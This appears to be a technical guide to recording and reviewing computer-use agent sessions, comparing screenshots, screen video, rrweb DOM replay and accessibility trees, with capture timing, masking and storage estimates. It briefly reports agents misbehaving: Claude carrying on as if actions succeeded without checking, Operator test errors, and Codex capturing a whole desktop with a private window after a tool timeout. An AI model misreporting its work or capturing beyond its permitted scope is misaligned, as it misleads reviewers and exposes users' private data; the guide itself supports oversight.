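# Screenshots, screen recordings and session replay for computer-use agents

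## What a visual record of an agent's session contains

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by clicking, typing and scrolling in a browser or on a desktop, as a person would. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all offer such agents or the components to build them. Most of these agents work from images of the screen, and many products save those images, or capture others, so that people can later review what happened. The saved images form a visual record of a run, which is one attempt at a task, from the instruction until the agent stops. Often the viewer is someone who did not watch the run, such as a manager checking an order, an engineer looking for the cause of a failure or, occasionally, a lawyer.

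Suppose an office dishwasher needs a new door seal, part number DS-4410. An employee tells an agent to order one from a web shop for no more than 40 euros including delivery, and to save the invoice as a PDF in the Invoices folder. The agent finds the seal, orders it, downloads the invoice and reports that it has finished. Vendors have similar tasks in mind. Microsoft suggests agents that check supplier portals and e-commerce sites for stock and delivery estimates, and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists reconciling invoices among its sample tasks.

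### The loop behind the pictures

Agents from different companies work in much the same way. A program captures the screen and sends the image to the model with the instruction. The model returns an action, such as a left click at given coordinates. The program performs the action, captures the screen again and sends the new image to the model. This repeats until the model returns no further actions or the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the model behind an early browser agent called Operator, divides this cycle into perception, reasoning and action. Google's *Computer use* describes the same loop for developers to build.

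Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes an arrangement in which the model does not operate the machine directly. The developer's program receives each request, carries it out and sends back the result, so every image and click passes through software that the developer controls. The agent's own screenshots are therefore the cheapest record to keep. The program has already captured them, and the developer is already paying for the model to read them, at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 input tokens each (tokens are the units in which providers bill). Saving a copy takes a little code and some disk space, whereas a video needs a second process that films the display. Developers may have to write the saving code themselves, because OpenAI's sample program instructs the model to hold screenshots in memory and Anthropic leaves storage to the developer.

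The program takes these screenshots for the model, so a reviewer sees what the model saw. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the programming agent Claude Code shrinks a MacBook Pro screen from 3456×2234 pixels to about 1372×887 before the model sees it, which leaves about a sixth of the pixels. The smaller images are the right ones to check when working out why the agent misread a price, although the actual price may be hard to read in them.

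There are also fewer pictures than actions. Anthropic's current tool lets the model request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and only two of its 17 operations, screenshot and zoom, have to return an image. OpenAI's equivalent sends an ordered list of actions, after which the program captures the screen once. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI instead recommends having the model write a script, which may contain loops and conditions, so a single call can include many clicks. OpenAI also offers browser tools that let the model read the page as text and operate its controls by name, and a run that works this way may produce no pictures.

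For the door seal, the rounds of the loop might go like this:

| Round | What happened | Picture afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent clicks the search box, types "DS-4410", presses Enter | Results page with two versions of the seal |
| 2 | Agent clicks the first result | Product page, 31.50 euros |
| 3 | Agent clicks "Add to basket", then "Checkout" | Checkout form, delivery 4.90 euros |
| 4 | A person takes control, signs in and enters card details | None |
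| 5 | Agent clicks "Place order" | Confirmation page with an order number |
| 6 | Agent clicks "Download invoice", picks the folder, clicks "Save" | Browser's list of downloads |

The basket page came and went between the two clicks of round 3, and no picture shows it.

### Four forms of record, and the action log

Per-step screenshots are still images, ideally one for each action, that a reviewer looks through. Microsoft Copilot Studio, a service businesses use to build their own agents, keeps its records this way.

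A screen recording is a video of the displayed pixels. It continues whether or not the agent acts, so it can capture a shopping basket page or a pop-up that closed by itself, but it also includes all the time spent waiting for pages to load. Daytona, which supplies virtual desktops for agents, is one source of these recordings. In a worked example, OpenAI runs an agent on a Daytona desktop and plays back the recording at the end.

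A DOM replay looks like video, but the player rebuilds it from a recording of the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured representation of a page, and the changes to it. The open-source library rrweb produces replays of this type. They cover only what happens inside web pages, so a replay would not show the operating system dialog in which the agent picks the Invoices folder.

A live view shows the agent's screen while it works and sometimes lets a person take control, but by itself it does not save a record. Steel, which hosts browsers for agents, provides a live viewer during the run and a session recording afterward.

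The pictures usually come with an action log, which lists the actions the software executed, with times and parameters. Steel warns that neither its viewer nor its recording replaces the application's own logs, and advises developers to store the model's decision, the validated action and the execution result as structured events. These can differ, so a list of only the model's requests could include a click on "Place order" that never took place. When OpenAI's interface marks a call as "completed", the model has finished writing its request but the program has not yet clicked anything. When an action in one of Anthropic's batches fails, the program must stop and report the remaining actions as not executed. The agent's own account cannot replace the log either, because Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had succeeded without checking the result.

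### Session replay in Microsoft Copilot Studio

According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio's agents use a virtual mouse and keyboard to operate websites and desktop programs on a Windows computer. Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation* markets session replay to operations, security and compliance teams. The company's documentation is good evidence of which fields a reviewer gets, but it doesn't show how many errors reviewers find with them.

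A reviewer opens the agent's Activity section, selects a run and views it as a transcript or an activity map. The transcript is a step-by-step log that shows the agent's reasoning messages beside a screenshot for each action. In the activity map, selecting a computer-use action opens a side panel with a fuller record, including session replay. Microsoft defines session replay as a series of screenshots with navigation controls, so it is a slide show rather than a video.

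For every step, the panel lists the type of action, its coordinates, its time, the user context and the screenshot. A reviewer can use the coordinates to find where a click landed on the screenshot taken before it, because the screenshot taken afterward does not show this by itself. A summary gives the instruction and inputs, the duration, the number of actions and their average time, the number of screenshots, the machine's name and the logged-in user. Other fields list the websites and programs the agent opened and the credentials it used.

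The summary also counts human escalations. In Microsoft's usage, an agent escalates when it needs confirmation or more information from a person named in the settings, for example because a required value is missing or an instruction has two plausible readings. The run pauses until the person answers by email or in the activity map, and the agent then resumes from the paused step. If the results page in the door-seal run showed two versions of the part, a count of one might mean that the agent asked which to buy, while a count of zero means that it chose by itself.

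The detailed panel depends on a setting that sends the logs to Dataverse, Microsoft's business database. By default, the setting is on and the logs are kept for seven days, though administrators can extend that period. Administrators can also exclude screenshots from these logs, but the transcript still stores its own. Reviewers can export the session log to study offline. According to Microsoft's product presentation *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio*, only the agent's owner can open the screenshots and messages in the agent's history, so an outside reviewer needs the owner's help.

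### What users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's products can see

OpenAI and Anthropic aim their consumer agents at people who hand over a task and want the result. Their current help pages have much more about watching and interrupting a run than about reviewing one afterward.

ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer. During a task, the user follows progress in the conversation, approves access to new websites and confirms bookings, payments and other actions hard to reverse. At a login page, the user can check the web address, see a preview of the form and inspect the live site. The user can also ask for a link and take over the browser. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, based on a test just after OpenAI introduced the browser, reports that some takeovers failed because the interface froze or the login panel never appeared, and that takeovers worked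 better on an iPhone than on a Mac. After the task, the user has the conversation and the result. OpenAI lists screenshots among the things a user should check, but its help page doesn't describe a replay of a finished run.

OpenAI documented more for the product's retired predecessor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that screenshots stay in the conversation history until the user deletes the chat. It also says that the agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, a rule that protects passwords and card numbers and dates back to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). The compliance logs available to companies, it adds, included the conversation but not the individual actions in it.

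OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that ChatGPT can also work on the user's own computer, in desktop programs, in a browser inside the ChatGPT app or in the user's regular Chrome. On a Mac, ChatGPT needs a permission named Screen Recording to control desktop programs, and OpenAI's programming agent Codex asks for it too. Despite its name, the permission lets the agent see the screen, and granting it does not mean that the product saves a recording.

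Anthropic's consumer agents likewise use the person's own machine, so the live view is largely the screen itself. When Claude Code starts using the computer, the user gets a notification that it is doing so and that pressing Esc stops it. The software hides other programs' windows while the agent works. The terminal, where the session's text appears, stays visible to the user but is cut out of the screenshots. Claude Cowork, the version for office tasks, gives the user less to watch. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that on recent Macs the agent works in background windows while the person does something else, a change that Android Authority's *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026) reported on 3 September. Neither of Anthropic's help pages describes a replay. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork also works out of view, in a hidden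 tab of the Edge browser, and posts updates in a chat and a side panel.

Developers can get a fuller record because they decide what to save. OpenAI's sample application has a console for local test tasks, and OpenAI suggests inspecting the actions, screenshots and final state to judge whether the task succeeded.

### Three questions for a reviewer

Someone reviewing the record of the door-seal run may want to know whether the agent reached the goal, whether it did anything unwanted on the way, or who or what caused a particular change. Answering each question requires different evidence, and a run can look fine on one question and bad on another.

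The agent has reached the goal if, at the end, one DS-4410 seal is on order, the total is no more than 40 euros, and a readable invoice is in the Invoices folder. The last few screenshots help to confirm this, but it is better to check the shop's order page and the folder. OpenAI tells developers to check the actual outcome instead of relying only on the model's final answer. In one of its sample scripts, the agent fills in a form for a visitor's badge, and the script then reads the page and raises an error unless it finds the words "Badge ready: Mira".

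Unwanted actions may leave no trace on the last screen, so the reviewer needs the whole run. The agent could have accepted a paid guarantee, signed the office up for a newsletter, or ordered twice and cancelled once. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the model, run without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks, made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. The model dates from January 2025, so its error rate is no guide to today's, but the kinds of error are still instructive. Anyone who compared the food order with the request would spot the wrong item, but missing labels could go unnoticed for weeks in a mailbox that otherwise looked normal.

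The cause of a change is often the hardest thing to establish. Suppose the shop sends the seal to the company's old address. The agent may have typed that address, the shop may have filled it in from an earlier order, or the person who took over in round 4 may have selected it. The confirmation page looks the same in all three cases. A complete action log can show whether the agent typed the address, but there are no pictures of the takeover to help a reviewer decide between the other two explanations. On a shared computer, an agent in a background window and a person in the foreground can also make changes at the same time. An action in one program can affect another, too. Anthropic warns that when Claude clicks a link in a mail program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude access to Chrome. Copilot Studio's entries for user context, machine login and credentials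 help to establish whose account an action ran under, but if the agent and its owner use the same account, the reviewer still has to work out which of them acted.

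## Choosing between pixels, page structure and accessibility data

Some recordings are more useful than others for finding out how the old address got into the shop's checkout form. A video shows the address in its field. A recording of the page's structure may also show whether the address was there when the page opened or was added later. The accessibility tree, a list of buttons, fields and other elements that a browser or operating system exposes to screen readers, can supply the field's name and contents as text, in desktop programs as well as on web pages. A team has to choose which of these to record before the run, because a video does not contain the page structure or the accessibility data.

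### Filming the display or the page

Kernel, which hosts browsers for agents, records the whole display. According to Kernel's *Introducing Browser Session Replays for Web Agents*, the developer's program sends a request to start recording and can set a frame rate and a maximum length. The video tool ffmpeg, running on the same machine as the browser, then records the virtual display as compressed video until another request stops it. Kernel saves the video in encrypted storage.

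Recording the screen takes processing power that the browser also needs. Kernel's machines have no graphics chips, and when the company tried 1080p, the browsers slowed down and the recordings lost frames. Kernel now fixes the resolution and caps the frame rate. It also locks the display size while recording, because the live view reads the same display and resizing it could crash the recorder or the live view, or corrupt their output. The video will still miss a message that appears and disappears between two frames. Some of a page's slowness may also come from the recorder.

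Browserbase, another browser host, records video of the page instead. It uses Chrome's control interface for developers to get pictures of the viewport, the part of the window that shows the page. The system takes a picture only when the page visibly changes, stamps it with the time, saves it as a PNG file and moves it to storage at once. Other machines then turn every ten seconds of the session into a piece of H.264 video, a common compressed format. Because the video tool ffmpeg starts each piece at time zero, Browserbase's software overwrites the timing data so that the pieces join up. Encoding the video away from the browser leaves more processing power for the agent's work.

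PNG files preserve every pixel, whereas H.264 video usually discards some detail. If a price is too blurred to read in the video, a reviewer can ask the host for the original frame, provided the host still has it. A recording of the display should include the browser's address bar and dialogs, which a recording of the viewport leaves out. Browserbase can record up to ten tabs on a common timeline, so a reviewer can switch tabs and see what a background page was doing at the same moment.

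Neither kind of video contains the page's underlying code or data. A "Download invoice" link looks the same wherever it leads. A form can contain hidden values, such as a product code or a customer number, that the browser sends without displaying them. Text in a video is stored as pixels, so anyone searching 500 recordings for "DS-4410" first needs software that recognises the text in the frames.

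### Recording page structure with rrweb

rrweb's recorder is a script that runs inside the web page. It begins with a full snapshot, which rrweb's *Serialization* (2018) describes in detail. The script goes through the DOM, writes out every element and piece of text in a form that a computer can store, and gives each one a number. It copies the current contents of form fields into the snapshot, because the page's HTML code does not reflect what someone has typed. It also copies in the style rules that govern the page's appearance, expands shortened web addresses and replaces the page's own scripts with inactive placeholders.

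From then on, the recorder saves only changes and input. A browser feature called MutationObserver notifies it when the page adds, removes or changes an element. The recorder also saves mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and typing, with their times. If "Place order" is element 214, the entry for a click on it needs little more than the number 214 and the time. The recorder can also take a new full snapshot at set intervals. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, says its recorder similarly takes a snapshot of the page and its styles, then records timestamped events.

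Playback takes place in the viewer's browser. *How does session replay work Part3*, by rrweb maintainer yz-yu, explains that the player builds the page from the full snapshot and then applies each change after its original delay. When a viewer jumps to the third minute, the player applies all the earlier changes at once and continues at normal speed. *How does session replay work Part4* covers the safeguards. The player puts the rebuilt page in a sandboxed frame that blocks scripts, pop-ups and form submissions, so replaying a click on "Place order" cannot place a second order. It draws an animation to mark the click. It also imitates a button's hover effect, because scripts cannot trigger that effect directly. The player therefore adds the pointer and the button highlight seen in a replay, based on recorded events.

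Cloudflare's *Session recording*, the documentation for a recorder built on rrweb, lists several gaps:

- A canvas, an area in which a page's script draws freely, appears as a blank placeholder. Many online drawing tools, maps and charts use one.
- The recording omits WebGL graphics, which pages use for three-dimensional scenes.
- It omits the contents of cross-origin frames, which are parts of a page that come from another site. Payment forms often work this way.
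- It includes the frame around a video or audio player but neither the media nor the state of playback.
- It masks the contents of all input fields by default.

Some of these gaps come from settings that a developer can change. rrweb can record canvases and cross-origin frames, but both options are off by default. Recording a cross-origin frame also requires running rrweb's script inside that frame, which a shop's payment provider is unlikely to allow. Replaying a canvas requires removing the sealed frame around the page, and rrweb's guide labels that option unsafe. rrweb also masks less than Cloudflare does, hiding only passwords by default. Two products built on rrweb can therefore record the same checkout quite differently, so a reviewer needs to know the settings before interpreting a blank space.

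### When the replay differs from what was displayed

A DOM recording may depend on files it doesn't contain. By default, rrweb saves an image's address rather than the image itself, so the player has to fetch the image again. If the shop has since replaced the photo of the door seal, the replay shows the new one. If the shop has deleted the photo, or it requires a login the reviewer lacks, the replay has a gap in its place. rrweb doesn't collect fonts by default either, and a substitute font can change where lines break or push a button down the page.

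Style rules are safer because rrweb tries to copy them into the recording. But browsers sometimes block scripts from reading a style sheet from another site, and the player may then have to load it again. If the style sheet is missing or has changed, the replay can show different text as well as different colours. For example, shops often include messages such as "Out of stock" in the page and use a style rule to hide them until they apply. Without that rule, the replay would show a warning that the agent never saw.

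Browserbase used rrweb before it switched to video, and it reports that some replays were missing large sections of the page. Other replays looked right at first glance but were wrong. Some of these, played back days later, showed current data instead of what had been on the screen. Browserbase's examples are a weather display and a clock. rrweb disables the page's scripts during playback, so a clock driven by a script should not advance. Images or other content fetched again during playback are a likelier cause, although Browserbase does not say what caused the errors. Whatever the cause, a reviewer could miss such an error, because a wrong price may look no more suspicious than the correct one.

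Smaller differences can matter when a reviewer asks what the agent clicked. In a support article for Dynatrace, another monitoring company, kanako_sato (2023) warns that a replay can look slightly different from the original browser, which may shift the mouse pointer by a few pixels. On a crowded page, that could put the pointer over the neighbouring button, so the element number in the recorded event is better evidence than the pointer's position. rrweb's documentation calls its replay "pixel perfect" but includes no test to support the claim.

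Converting a DOM recording into a video adds another source of error. PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use websites, plays rrweb recordings in a browser and films the result. It reports in *Multimodal models need video. We froze time to give it to them* that busy machines produced videos that froze for several seconds or skipped parts of the session, and that the same recording could yield videos of different lengths. PostHog fixed this by controlling the browser's clock and advancing it one frame at a time, a method it has used since March 2026. The same data now give the same video each time, although a photo missing from the replay will still be missing from the video. It makes sense to keep the original events along with any video made from them.

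### Reading the accessibility tree

An entry in an accessibility tree typically contains an element's role, name and state. For the last click of the order, the entry might be "button, 'Place order', enabled". Some entries also contain a value, such as the text in a field, or the element's position and size on the screen. On a web page, the browser gets this information from the HTML and from labels the page's developer added. In a desktop program, standard buttons and menus usually supply it, and the operating system passes it on to screen readers and other software with permission to read it. A recorder can request the tree after each step and save it as text.

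*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 22,625 demonstrations of computer tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, collected to train agents. People performed the tasks on their own computers while a background program recorded screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and accessibility trees. A browser plugin saved the HTML of web pages.

The tree helped mainly to explain the clicks. A mouse signal contains only coordinates, so the program searched the tree or the HTML for the element most likely to be at that point and extracted its text. A reviewer could then read that a click had landed on "Save" instead of working it out from the screen position. If the element had too little text, a GPT model guessed its meaning. Those guesses are useful to someone checking training data, but a record of an agent's run should distinguish them from labels found in the tree or the HTML. For each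 action, the interface showed a description, a short video clip and the tree, and the full video was available for context. Wang and colleagues still gave the agent screenshots rather than trees as its view of the computer.

Accessibility trees can include text that a screenshot misses. According to OpenAI's *Work with Apps on macOS*, ChatGPT reads most compatible programs through the Mac's accessibility interface. In a terminal, it reads the last 200 lines, some of which may have scrolled out of view.

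However, a tree contains very little of a program's appearance. Even if it lists the position of every element, it usually leaves out colours and type sizes, and it may not show that a cookie notice was covering the "Checkout" button. An icon that the developer never labelled may appear only as "button", and a product photo without a description has no useful content. The tree also reproduces developers' errors, so a custom tick box may be listed as unticked while the screen shows a tick. Wang and colleagues kept only the essential attributes so that their program could fetch each tree quickly, and a reviewer cannot recover the others.

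### Why Kernel and Cloudflare chose differently

Kernel wanted its replays to help with debugging, audits and customer support. It considers DOM replay lossy because it can miss important transitions, changing states and anything the browser draws without altering the page's structure. Kernel therefore offers "true video recordings of what the browser saw".

Cloudflare, whose customers also run automated browsers on its machines, chose structured events because they are lightweight and easy to inspect. Developers can download a list of events for each tab and play them in rrweb's player. They can also retrieve the tab's network requests, with the data sent, the server's response codes and the timing where available. The request that placed the door seal order might contain the delivery address and the quantity. A video would not include that request, and the address could be readable in it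 even though the replay masks the field on the form. Cloudflare also plans to let developers inspect the page's structure and error messages at any point in a recording, according to its post *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings*.

Browserbase and Kernel are both describing products they sell, but Browserbase's criticism of rrweb deserves more weight than Kernel's because Browserbase ran the library for its own customers before replacing it. None of the three companies supports its case with measurements. Browserbase calls rrweb cheaper to store without giving file sizes, and Kernel doesn't report how often DOM replays fail. PostHog says a typical recording contains "many megabytes" of text but gives no video size for comparison.

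The difference in size will depend on the page. A static form generates few events as someone fills it in, while a page with live share prices or constant animation generates many, and Cloudflare warns that such pages produce larger recordings. How much video needs encoding also depends on how much people watch. Browserbase's customers replay only about 8 percent of sessions, so its new design can encode the first 30 seconds in advance and the rest only on request. A team that needs figures for its own work could record ten runs both ways, compare the file sizes, and check the replays against the video for missing or altered content.

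### OpenAI's change from Chronicle to Computer History

In August 2026, OpenAI moved from pictures to events in a product with a different purpose. Chronicle, a research preview, recorded a person's own work on a Mac so that Codex could refer to it later. OpenAI's *Chronicle* explains that the software captured the screen, and background agents turned the images and any text recognised in them into written notes. While running, the software deleted captures older than six hours. OpenAI warned that the background agents quickly used up a subscriber's allowance.

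Chronicle's replacement, Computer History, launched on 13 August. It records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between programs through the Mac's accessibility features instead of taking screenshots, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI's New Computer History Feature* quotes Dominik Kundel of OpenAI as saying that this lets it capture memories "faster and more efficiently". OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the two systems' accuracy.

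A record without screenshots can still be harmful. In *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, Constantin (2026) reports that the feature stores its notes unencrypted, as Chronicle did. International Business Times Australia notes, however, that the software reads text after the user has typed it and doesn't intercept each keystroke.

Computer History's notes are worded more cautiously than an agent's usual report of success. MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* shows one that covers ten minutes of work in just under 700 words. It records that the writer had queued a picture for upload, but that no completed upload was observed. That distinction helps a reviewer, because the upload might have finished after the ten minutes ended. But a model writes these notes, and the events behind them stay on the Mac for no more than 48 hours. After that, nobody can check a doubtful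 sentence against the original clicks. Computer History may be good enough for finding yesterday's document, but a reviewer of an agent's run should keep the events themselves.

### The door-seal order in each kind of record

Suppose the office had recorded the order as a video, as a DOM replay with Cloudflare's default settings, and as an accessibility tree saved after each round. Apart from the takeover in round 4, when all the recorders were off, the main moments would look like this:

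| Moment | Video | DOM replay | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of the seal in the results | Photos, names and prices | Names, prices and link addresses; photos if the shop still has them online | Names and prices; photos only if the shop described them |
| Basket page in round 3 | Visible if a frame caught it | Present if the recorder started before the agent moved on | Missing |
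| Delivery address on the checkout form | Readable | Masked | Readable text with the field's name |
| Order number on the confirmation page | Readable | Searchable text | Searchable text |
| Choice of folder for the invoice | Visible in a recording of the display, missing from one of the viewport | Missing | Folder and "Save" button, if the tree covers the desktop |

Even the DOM replay may miss the basket page. By default, rrweb waits for a page to finish loading before it starts recording, so the page may not appear if the agent leaves sooner. The agent's choice between the two seals is easier to reconstruct, because the DOM recording contains the first result's link address, which identifies the product even if both versions have similar names.

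A DOM recording could help most with the wrong delivery address. If only passwords were masked, the snapshot of the checkout page would show whether the address was already in the form when recording began. If the address appeared later, the recording would show when the field changed. rrweb also has an option, off by default, that marks whether an input event came directly from the user. This could help distinguish an address that someone typed from one that the shop's script filled in, though it would not show whether the agent or the employee typed it.

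Recording was paused during the takeover in round 4. If the field was empty at the end of round 3 and contained the old address at the start of round 5, it changed during the takeover, and neither the DOM recording nor the accessibility trees would show whether the employee or the shop changed it. The trees could still show which folder the agent picked for the invoice.

### Choosing by task

A record of work in a drawing program needs images because the drawing is the result. In a browser, the drawing area is often a canvas that rrweb leaves blank, and a desktop program has no web page for rrweb to record. The accessibility tree may list the menus and tools but is unlikely to describe the drawing itself.

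Remote desktops create a similar problem. The local computer receives pictures of a distant machine's screen, so the local accessibility tree may contain only a window with an image in it. If the team can install software on the distant machine, it can collect the tree there. To search many runs, the team needs text, which the action log, the tree and the DOM recording can all provide. Pictures have to go through text recognition first, as they did in Chronicle.

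| Task | Main record | Useful addition | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | DOM recording, with the relevant fields unmasked where policy allows | Screenshot just before submission; network requests | Shows when each field changed, while the screenshot preserves what the page looked like |
| Drawing program | Video or full-size screenshots | Action log and the saved drawing | Page structure and accessibility data omit most of the drawing |
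| Remote desktop | Video of the remote screen | Accessibility tree and action log from the remote machine | The local computer has little more than pictures |
| Search across many runs | Action log and text from the accessibility tree or DOM | Screenshots linked to each step | Text is quick to search, and the pictures let a reviewer check what the search finds |

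## Setting up capture: timing, masking, storage and retention

After choosing screenshots, screen recordings or session replay, a team still has to decide when to capture the screen, what to mask and how long to keep the files. Otherwise the product's defaults apply, and changing them later cannot recover screens that the recorder never captured.

### When to take each picture

A screenshot taken just before an action shows what the agent was about to click, and one taken afterward shows the result. If the agent performs one action at a time, one screenshot can often do both, because the screen usually stays the same between one click and the next. Microsoft tells developers that a screenshot of the starting state is optional, but it is worth having. If the shop's basket already contained a door seal from last week, the order might include two, and without that first screenshot a reviewer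 could wrongly conclude that the agent added both.

A screenshot can go out of date while the model chooses its next action. For example, an advert may load late and push the "Place order" button down the page, so the click lands on something else. One of OpenAI's sample programs guards against this by rechecking the button's position immediately before it clicks. A recorder can take a new screenshot at the same moment to preserve the address and total shown when the agent placed the order.

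Batches of actions leave longer gaps between screenshots. Anthropic notes that Claude typically ends each batch with a screenshot, and developers can instruct it to do so every time. To fill the gaps within a batch, the developer's program can save a screenshot around every click and send the model only the last one. The extra screenshots take up disk space but use no tokens.

A picture can also be taken too early. A tenth of a second after a click, the screen may still show the old page, an empty one or a spinning wheel, because the browser has to send a request, wait for the server and draw the new page. If the picture taken after "Place order" shows the checkout form, a reviewer may conclude that the click missed. The agent works from the same picture, so it may click again and order a second seal.

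The simplest remedy is a fixed pause. Anthropic's tool includes a "wait" action of up to 300 seconds for this purpose. But a fixed pause can be too short for a slow page, and it wastes time on a fast one. A program can instead wait until the page has made no network requests for, say, half a second, or until two successive pictures match. Either rule needs a time limit, because a page with a rotating advert may never settle. If the program logs each time the limit runs out, a reviewer can tell that the page may have been only half loaded.

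The final screenshot can fail even in a released product. In July 2026, OpenAI listed a known issue in which the cloud browser's final screenshot could be blank even though the task had succeeded. It told users to check the linked source or the result before trying again, but did not give a cause.

### The chance of catching a brief message

A screenshot taken after the page settles may miss a message that appears for one second after a click. A recorder that takes screenshots at a fixed interval has some chance of catching it.

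Suppose the recorder takes a picture every *T* seconds and a message stays on the screen for *d* seconds. If the two timings are unrelated, the wait between the message's appearance and the next picture is equally likely to be any length from 0 to *T*. The recorder catches the message if that wait is shorter than *d*. When *d* is smaller than *T*, this happens in a fraction *d*/*T* of cases, and when *d* is at least as large as *T*, it always happens:

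P(message appears in a picture) = min(1, *d*/*T*)

With a picture every five seconds, a one-second notice therefore has a 20 percent chance of appearing in the record.

| Interval between pictures | One-second notice | Three-second notice | Pictures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 100% | 100% | 7,200 |
| 1 second | 100% | 100% | 3,600 |
| 2 seconds | 50% | 100% | 1,800 |
| 5 seconds | 20% | 60% | 720 |
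| 10 seconds | 10% | 30% | 360 |

A long interval between screenshots may be enough to find a recurring problem. If a one-second notice appears once in each of ten runs, the chance of capturing it at least once with a screenshot every five seconds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. For a single disputed run, the chance is 20 percent.

The formula doesn't apply to screenshots tied to actions, because their timing isn't random. If a click immediately triggers a one-second notice and the program always waits two seconds before taking its screenshot, it will miss the notice in every run. A video, or extra screenshots at a steady interval, would also record the screen between the per-step screenshots.

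### Hiding fields and regions

A DOM recorder can mask a field by replacing its contents before saving anything. BrowserOS, the maker of the agent browser BrowserOS neo, does this for every field that a page marks as a password. This rule would miss card numbers, one-time codes and access keys, which often go into ordinary text fields. Cloudflare masks all input fields by default, which covers them but also hides details such as an order's quantity and delivery address.

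A screenshot has no labeled fields to redact, so a program must find the sensitive area and cover it. It can use fixed coordinates, get an element's position from the browser, or search the image with text recognition. Fixed coordinates fail when the page scrolls, and text recognition can miss small or unusual type. If the page moves between the search and the screenshot, the program covers the wrong area. A solid block is safer than a blur because light blurring can leave the text recoverable.

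Masking a screenshot may leave the hidden information readable in the prompt or the action log. When Claude types into a field, its request contains the literal text, so a log that stores the request also contains that text. For tasks that need a login, Anthropic suggests putting the username and password in the prompt. Anyone who can read the prompt or the log can then read the password, even if the password field shows only dots.

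Network records can leak in the same way. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* describes the recorder in AgentCore Browser, Amazon's cloud service that runs browsers for agents. The recorder captures page changes, form interactions, error messages and network requests, so an address hidden in the replay might still appear in a request.

Masking the saved file doesn't change what the model's provider received, either. OpenAI's developer examples turn off response storage, but the company warns that this doesn't end every form of data retention, and that a company hosting the browser has its own policy. OpenAI recommends keeping credentials out of page text and screenshots.

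Reviewers cannot check what masking hides. If the record of the door-seal order masks the address and the total, a reviewer cannot see that the seal is going to the old office or confirm that the agent stayed under 40 euros. As a compromise, a program can compare the values before masking them and save only the results, such as "address matches company record: no" and "total within limit: yes", but the reviewer then has to trust the comparison. Alternatively, the team can keep an unmasked copy for a few days and let only one or two named people open it.

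### Stopping capture while a person types

Some products stop taking screenshots when a person takes control, as OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent did. OpenAI's current product works differently. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, the service that includes the cloud browser, on 9 July. The cloud browser could not sign in to websites at first, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August.

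The user types a username and password into this form, which sends them directly to the remote browser. According to OpenAI, the model cannot see them and ChatGPT does not store them. This promise is narrower than the rule for Operator because it covers only what the user enters in the form. The user can still take over the browser for other steps, but the current help page does not mention whether screenshots stop during a takeover, so someone entering a card number shouldn't assume that they do.

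The browser also stays logged in after the task ends, until the session expires or the user clears the site's data. Notebookcheck points out that the stored cookie gives access to the account without the password or the second factor. A later order could therefore start already signed in. Its record would contain no pause for signing in, and its first screenshots might show the user's name, address and past orders.

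When capture is deliberately paused while a person takes over, the log should record when it stopped, when it resumed and who had control. Otherwise a reviewer cannot distinguish the takeover from a recorder crash. Screenshots taken just before and after the takeover also help, because they show what changed in between.

A recorder can also capture too much when something fails. *Privacy incident exposes risks in screen-capable agents*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that after Codex's page screenshot tool timed out on 9 June 2026, Codex captured the whole desktop without asking, including an unrelated private browser window, and put the image in the transcript. This is one user's unverified account, but a team can easily test for the failure by making the normal screenshot fail and seeing what the software does next. Running the agent on a separate virtual machine limits the damage, because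 no private windows are open there. BrowserOS limits it by loading its replay recorder only into tabs that the agent opened.

### How much space the recordings need

Storage needs depend mostly on the size of the screenshots. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends starting with 1280×720 pixels for the Claude 4.6 models and 1920×1080 for Opus 4.7. At three bytes per pixel, an uncompressed 1280×720 screenshot takes about 2.8 megabytes. If PNG compression reduces this to a tenth, each screenshot takes about 280 kilobytes. Plain forms usually compress better than that, and shop pages full of photos compress worse.

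A run of 300 steps with one picture each then takes 300 × 0.28, or about 83 megabytes. If the run lasts an hour and the recorder uses 1 megabit per second, the video takes 3,600 seconds ÷ 8 bits per byte, or 450 megabytes. The last two columns below show how much a team stores at any time if it records 1,000 such runs a day and deletes each recording after a week or after 183 days, about six months.

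| Recording | One run | 1,000 runs | Kept for 7 days | Kept for 183 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 screenshots, 1280×720 | 83 MB | 83 GB | 0.6 TB | 15 TB |
| 300 screenshots, 1920×1080 | 187 MB | 187 GB | 1.3 TB | 34 TB |
| One hour of video at 1 megabit per second | 450 MB | 450 GB | 3.2 TB | 82 TB |
| A 1280×720 screenshot every second for an hour | 995 MB | 995 GB | 7.0 TB | 182 TB |

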